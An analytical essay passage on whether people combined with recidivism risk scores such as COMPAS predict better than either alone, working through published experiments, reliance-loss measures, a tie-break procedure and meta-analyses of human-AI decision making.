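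Judges also rarely learn the outcomes of their decisions, so they may overestimate rare risks, as Lin and colleagues' participants did without feedback. Judges in Dane County required cash bail less often than the recommendation called for, but this does not show that they estimated risk accurately. They may have overestimated it and still thought cash bail was too harsh for most people.

Judges' decisions reflect their legal duties as well as their predictions, so every study of those decisions makes judges look like worse forecasters than they are. Lay participants rarely had this disadvantage. A court could measure judges' predictions separately by asking them to write down the risk as a percentage before each decision, and showing them a risk score in a random half of the cases. The lay experiments suggest that the percentages would move towards the score much more than the decisions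 would.

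## What a slightly better algorithm can add to human judgment

A risk score can improve an official's predictions even if it is no more accurate than the official, as long as the two make different mistakes. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. Whether this is possible depends on the gap between their accuracies, how often they disagree, and whether anyone can tell which is right when they disagree. In the experiments on recidivism, people and scores disagreed often, but neither people nor statistical models were much good at telling which was right.

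### Choosing between the crowd and COMPAS

In Dressel and Farid's study, the crowd was right about 67.0% of the defendants and COMPAS about 65.2%. According to Dartmouth College, they made the same prediction for 69.2%, so they disagreed about the other 30.8%. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one of them is right. If h is the share of defendants for whom only the crowd was right, and s the share for whom only COMPAS was, then

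h + s = 30.8 and h − s = 67.0 − 65.2 = 1.8,

which gives h = 16.3 and s = 14.5. The rest of the table follows.

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd right | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Crowd wrong | 14.5% | 18.5% |

Someone who always knew whether to follow the crowd or the algorithm would be right about 81.5% of the defendants, far more than either alone. Someone who chose correctly in a share q of the disagreements would be right about 50.7 + 30.8q percent, and choosing by coin toss would give 66.1%. Beating the crowd requires choosing correctly in more than 16.3 / 30.8, or 53%, of the disagreements, which is only slightly better than chance.

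This threshold is low because the crowd and COMPAS were almost equally accurate. If an algorithm were right 80% of the time and a person 60%, and they disagreed about 30 defendants in 100, the algorithm would be right in 25 of the disagreements and the person in 5. A chooser would then have to be right in more than 83% of the disagreements to do better than copying the algorithm. Copying brings most of the possible benefit when the gap in accuracy is large, but very little when it is small, and most of the benefit then depends on choosing well.

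When two predictions disagree, though, there may be no way to tell which is right. Two people who predict by tossing coins will disagree half the time. Someone who always picked the right guess when they disagreed would be 75% accurate, but nobody could know which coin to follow. Similarly, only someone with hindsight could be sure of reaching the 81.5% ceiling. That ceiling would be higher if the mistakes of the crowd and COMPAS were unrelated, because both would then have been wrong about 11.5% of the defendants (0.330 × 0.348) instead of 18.5%.

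### Looking for a rule

Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, used the same data to look for a rule that could make the choice. They gave each defendant a crowd score out of 10, equal to half the number of workers who had predicted a new arrest, and counted a score of 5 or more as a "yes" for both the crowd and COMPAS. Ten votes out of 20 therefore became a "yes", which probably explains why their shares differ a little from those above. Both predictions were correct for 49.0% of the defendants, only COMPAS's for 16.2%, only the crowd's for 15.9%, and neither for 18.9%. This puts COMPAS 0.3 points ahead of the crowd, whereas it was 1.8 points behind in the earlier figures. With gaps this small, the treatment of tied votes can decide which forecaster is "slightly better".

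The crowd gave more weight than COMPAS to the number of earlier convictions and to whether the charge was a felony. When the two disagreed, the crowd tended to predict reoffending for people over 32 with two to five earlier convictions, while COMPAS tended to predict it for younger and middle-aged adults with none. But within each of these groups, the people who reoffended looked much like those who did not, so knowing the type of disagreement was little help in telling which prediction was right.

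Tan and colleagues then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the defendants about whom the crowd and COMPAS disagreed. Some models predicted rearrest directly, and others predicted which of the two scores to trust. The table shows how well these defendants could be ranked using different kinds of information.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| COMPAS score alone | 0.49 |
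| Facts about the case | 0.52 |
| Crowd score alone | 0.56 |
| Facts and crowd score | 0.59 |
| Facts, crowd score and COMPAS score | 0.60 |

The AUCs varied by about 0.05 to 0.07 between random splits of the data, so the final increase from 0.59 to 0.60 is too small to be meaningful. The researchers conclude that human and COMPAS decisions differed, but not in ways that could significantly improve predictions.

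This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each test used fewer than 70 defendants. The best combined model wrongly flagged 44% of the non-reoffenders and missed 45% of the reoffenders, so it was right in about 55% or 56% of the disagreements. If it did as well on all of them, total accuracy would be

49.0 + 0.555 × 32.1 ≈ 66.8%,

which is 1.6 points more than COMPAS alone. The experiment was too small to tell a gain of that size from luck. However, the model that left out COMPAS had almost the same error rates, 44% and 46%, so COMPAS would deserve hardly any of the credit. Bansak's logistic regression did slightly better on the same 1,000 defendants without using any human answers. Fitting a better formula to more cases was at least as useful as combining two mediocre forecasts.

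Tan and colleagues suspect that judges might complement a score better than the crowd does, because judges know more than the seven facts in the vignettes. But COMPAS also had extra information, from its questionnaire, and still did no better than chance at ranking the defendants on whom it and the crowd disagreed.

### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

A person who sees a score can lose accuracy by following it too often, too rarely, or for the wrong defendants. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They object to the usual definition of good reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because meeting it requires hindsight. If a score is right 70% of the time in similar cases, a person who follows it has not relied on it too much just because it turns out to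 be wrong in this one.

Their framework treats the person's own answer and the algorithm's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The table defines the main quantities and applies them to an invented example of 100 disagreements. In 60 of these, the case is of a type that the score gets right 70% of the time. The other 40 are of a type that the person gets right 60% of the time. The person follows the score in 30 of the 100, picked haphazardly.

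| Quantity | Meaning | Right answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline (R₀) | Always following whichever source is better overall | 58 |
| Rational benchmark (R) | Following whichever source is likelier to be right in each kind of case | 66 |
| Benchmark at the person's reliance (Rᵐ) | Choosing the best cases, but following the score only as often as the person does | 54 |
| Actual performance (B) | What the person achieves | 46.8 |

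The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 8 right answers, is the most that combining the two sources could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, these are 12 / 8 = 1.5 and 7.2 / 8 = 0.9. The person loses more by following the score too rarely than by following it in the wrong cases, and would have done better by copying it every time. Complementary performance requires B to exceed the baseline.

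Guo and colleagues applied these measures to Fogliato and colleagues' Pennsylvania experiment, in which some participants saw the score immediately and others answered before seeing it. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them recognise the defendants for whom the score was better than their own judgment. The two groups were about equally accurate, but Guo and colleagues point out that the group that saw the score immediately had a slightly higher baseline, and so made less of what was available to it. They also found that people with the score did better than unaided people when giving percentages, but only about as well when answering yes or no.

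These findings are tentative. People who saw the score immediately never gave an answer of their own, so measuring their reliance on it requires inferring what they would have said without it. Almost every combination of facts also occurs only once, so the main calculation in effect assumes that an ideal chooser could know the recorded outcomes in advance. This makes the benchmark resemble the 81.5% ceiling for the 2018 data and probably counts some bad luck as poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

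When participants in the Pennsylvania experiment overruled the model, they were right about 37% of the time. They needed to be right more than half of the time for overruling to improve accuracy. Their final yes-or-no answers contradicted the model in 34.6% of cases, and overall they were right 57.5% of the time, against 66.3% for the model. By the arithmetic used for the crowd and COMPAS, only the participant was right in 12.9% of cases and only the model in 21.7%. The former jurors in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment did worse. They contradicted the program in 22.7% of their final answers and were right in about 18% of those.

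Some of the Pennsylvania overrides occurred because participants tended to predict a rearrest at a 40% risk, not because they thought the model was wrong. Even so, neither group came close to judging well enough to add to the algorithm's predictions.

### Letting a second person break the tie

If people are bad at judging an algorithm's advice, one option is to combine their predictions with the algorithm's without showing them the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure of this kind, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an algorithm make separate predictions. If they agree, the prediction stands. If they disagree, a second person makes an independent prediction, which is final.

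Suppose that each person is right with probability p, that the algorithm is right with probability a, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The procedure gives the right answer if the first person and the algorithm are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person is right too:

accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

For people who are right 62% of the time and an algorithm that is right 67% of the time, this is

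0.415 + 0.127 + 0.158 = 0.70.

The result is more accurate than the algorithm alone, even though both people are less accurate than the algorithm. With p at 62%, the procedure would be more accurate than either the algorithm or a single person as long as the algorithm's accuracy is between about 50% and 73%. It would require a second opinion in 46% of cases.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-break procedure using answers that people had given without advice in ten earlier datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the algorithm's advice. Across the ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advised people. In the Pennsylvania experiment, which was one of the ten, the gain was 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 7.1.

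In those Pennsylvania cases, the algorithm was right 67% of the time, and the first person disagreed with it in 38% of them. The procedure narrowed but did not close the accuracy gap between advised people and the algorithm. Copying the algorithm every time would therefore have been even more accurate, contrary to what the formula for unrelated mistakes suggests.

The 5.8 points may also slightly overstate the procedure's advantage. The simulation used the algorithm's yes or no directly, at a cut-off of 50%, whereas advised participants saw only a percentage, and many said "yes" to a risk of 40%. Telling them the implied answer might have removed some of the difference. The gain was also uneven. It was 11.5 points for the least accurate third of participants, 3.2 for the middle third and 0.4 for the most accurate, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants gave about 21 answers each,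 and the researchers seem to have sorted them by the same answers that went into the simulation. Some of the "low performers" had just been unlucky, and a second opinion is especially good at correcting unlucky answers. On new cases, the differences between the three groups would probably be smaller.

The gain came from cases where people and algorithms disagreed. In the pooled results from the ten datasets, these made up about 34% of all cases, consisting of 21% where the algorithm was right and 13% where it was wrong.

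| When they disagreed | Algorithm right: share who sided with it | Algorithm wrong: share who rejected it | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advice | 34% | 80% | 52% |
| Independent tie-breakers | 71% | 47% | 62% |
| Always following the algorithm | 100% | 0% | 62% |

People who saw the advice had some ability to judge it, and accepted good advice more often than bad (34% against 20%). But they were so reluctant to change their minds that they missed most of the benefit. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend, so they sided with the algorithm much more often. Overall, they were about as accurate as a rule of always following it, so on average they added no accuracy. But their involvement meant that a human had reached the same conclusion as the final decision, which Berger and colleagues value for accountability, and a court might as well.

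### Why shared mistakes matter

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested the procedure on the 2018 answers of individual workers, paired with a logistic regression that used age and earlier convictions. The procedure was 2.3 points more accurate than a majority vote of three workers and needed 44% fewer people. But it was again less accurate than the algorithm alone, and its improvement over the majority vote was the smallest among the six datasets they studied. The largest was 10.4 points, for skin cancer.

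Shared mistakes reduce the benefit in two ways. If the first person and the algorithm are both wrong, they agree, and nobody asks for a second opinion. If only the first person is wrong, the second person has read the same facts and is likely to make the same mistake, which would settle the disagreement in favor of the wrong prediction.

Berger and colleagues also give a version of the formula for related judgments, with the relation measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two forecasters agree only as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. If the accuracies are again 62% for each person and 67% for the algorithm, and kappa is 0.3 both between the two people and between the first person and the algorithm, the majority vote's accuracy falls from 70.0% to 66.5%, just below the algorithm's.

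A kappa of 0.3 is realistic for these vignettes. Tan and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the 20 workers who judged a defendant gave the same answer. This means two workers picked at random would agree at least 66% of the time, compared with 53% by chance, for a kappa of almost 0.3.

In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the algorithm's; the rearrest data were the exception, by a small margin. This makes sense, because workers and formulas both relied mainly on age and criminal record. An algorithm may use different features of a skin lesion than a dermatologist does, but there are few ways to interpret a list of seven facts. A tie-break between officials who have different information, such as a probation officer who has interviewed the defendant and a judge who has only seen the file, could help more than these simulations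 suggest.

### Results from other tasks

The pattern is common outside criminal justice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

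| Performance of people with AI | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |

Green and Chen's first experiment fits this pattern, since people who saw the score still earned less than the score alone.

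Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an algorithm at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. In one experiment, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the algorithm 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm 73%, and the combination 69%. Reluctance to change one's mind could also produce part of this pattern. If people mostly keep their own answers, the combination will tend to do better than a weaker algorithm and worse than a stronger one. But reluctance can't explain why the combination beat both people and the algorithm at classifying birds, which seems to require some skill at choosing when to trust the algorithm.

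Results vary widely around the average, so it is a poor prediction for any single task. The bar is also slightly too high, because the better of two noisy measurements is often the one that benefited more from luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) disputes the analysis's pessimistic conclusion and emphasises giving people a chance to learn. That may work where feedback reveals an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses, but Green and Chen's participants used the score worse after seeing outcomes.

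*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as studies appear, supports the main result with an almost entirely different and more recent set of experiments. It too found that AI improved people's performance, but that the combination did not on average beat the better of the two alone. Splitting a task into parts for the person and the AI was associated with better results, compared with both people alone and the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to draw conclusions. In court, this might mean that a formula combines the recorded facts and the judge assesses only what the formula leaves out.

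The evidence on explanations is less consistent. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, whereas *AutoAnalysis* found larger improvements over people alone when the AI provided explanations. Another meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations added only small gains over AI support without them, and that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Green and Chen also found that explaining risk scores had little or no effect.

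Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts who received AI advice and concluded that an expert and an AI together beat either alone only when both perform at similar, high levels. When Lin and colleagues repeated the original Broward comparison, people and risk scores were similarly accurate, but neither was highly accurate, and an official who is wrong more than a third of the time is not well placed to notice when a score is wrong.

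### Small gains over many cases

A defender of risk scores could accept all of this and reply that complementary performance is the wrong standard. If officials will make the decisions anyway, a tool that slightly improves their decisions is useful even if the tool would do better alone. Courts also make so many decisions that a slight improvement could affect thousands of people.

The reply is right in principle, and the size of the gain is easy to estimate. Suppose that officials predict as well as the average worker in 2018 (62%), that the score is right 65.2% of the time, and that they disagree in 38% of cases. The score alone is then right in 20.6% of cases and the official alone in 17.4%. If officials switch to the score in a fifth of the disagreements, with no skill in choosing which, the gain is a fifth of the gap in accuracy, or 0.64 points. In a million cases:

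- 76,000 predictions change
- 41,200 of them go from wrong to right
- 34,800 go from right to wrong
- the net gain is 6,400 correct predictions.

A net gain of 6,400 correct predictions is worth having if the score costs little, but more than five times that many people would get a worse prediction. Whether the exchange is good depends on what the changed predictions lead to. If most of the new mistakes lead to needless detention, and most of the corrected ones would only have led to an unnecessary phone call from a probation officer, the court has made things worse. The gain would be much larger if officials chose even slightly better than at random. If they were right in 60% of the 76,000 changes, the net gain would be 15,200.

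A score may also correct a misconception. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* argues that valid risk assessments can overcome the natural but mistaken belief that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again. Lin and colleagues' unaided participants overestimated violent rearrest despite seeing the base rate, but an estimate for the individual defendant might be harder to ignore.

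A formula can also add consistency. If 80% of workers give the same answer about a typical defendant, one in five gives the opposite answer after reading the same facts. A formula treats identical records identically, which many people would consider fairer even if it were no more accurate. When forecasters state probabilities, reducing their inconsistency also makes their forecasts more accurate.

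A court could get some of this benefit by averaging the official's estimate with the score, instead of asking the official to choose. If the average gives weight w to the score, and D² is the average squared difference between the two estimates, the Brier reward is

w × (score's reward) + (1 − w) × (person's reward) + w(1 − w)D².

The last term is always positive when the two predictions differ, so averaging helps even if no one knows which is right. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the reward was 0.807 for the score and 0.756 for unaided people. If their predictions typically differed by 20 percentage points, a simple average would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the 0.786 people earned when they saw the score and decided for themselves.

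Copying the score would still have earned more. Giving the person some weight improves on copying only if D² is greater than the gap between the two rewards. Here the gap is 0.051, so the person and the score must typically differ by more than 23 points. The less accurate the person is compared with the score, the larger this difference must be. At 30 points, the best average would put about 78% of the weight on the score and earn 0.811, which is 0.004 more than copying.

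Consistency also has a drawback, because a formula makes the same mistake about everyone with the same record, in every courtroom that uses it. When officials differ, a defendant whom one of them misjudges may do better with another. Letting officials overrule the formula reduces this problem but brings back some of the inconsistency. Consistency is also not a reason to prefer COMPAS, because the two-input formula is just as consistent.
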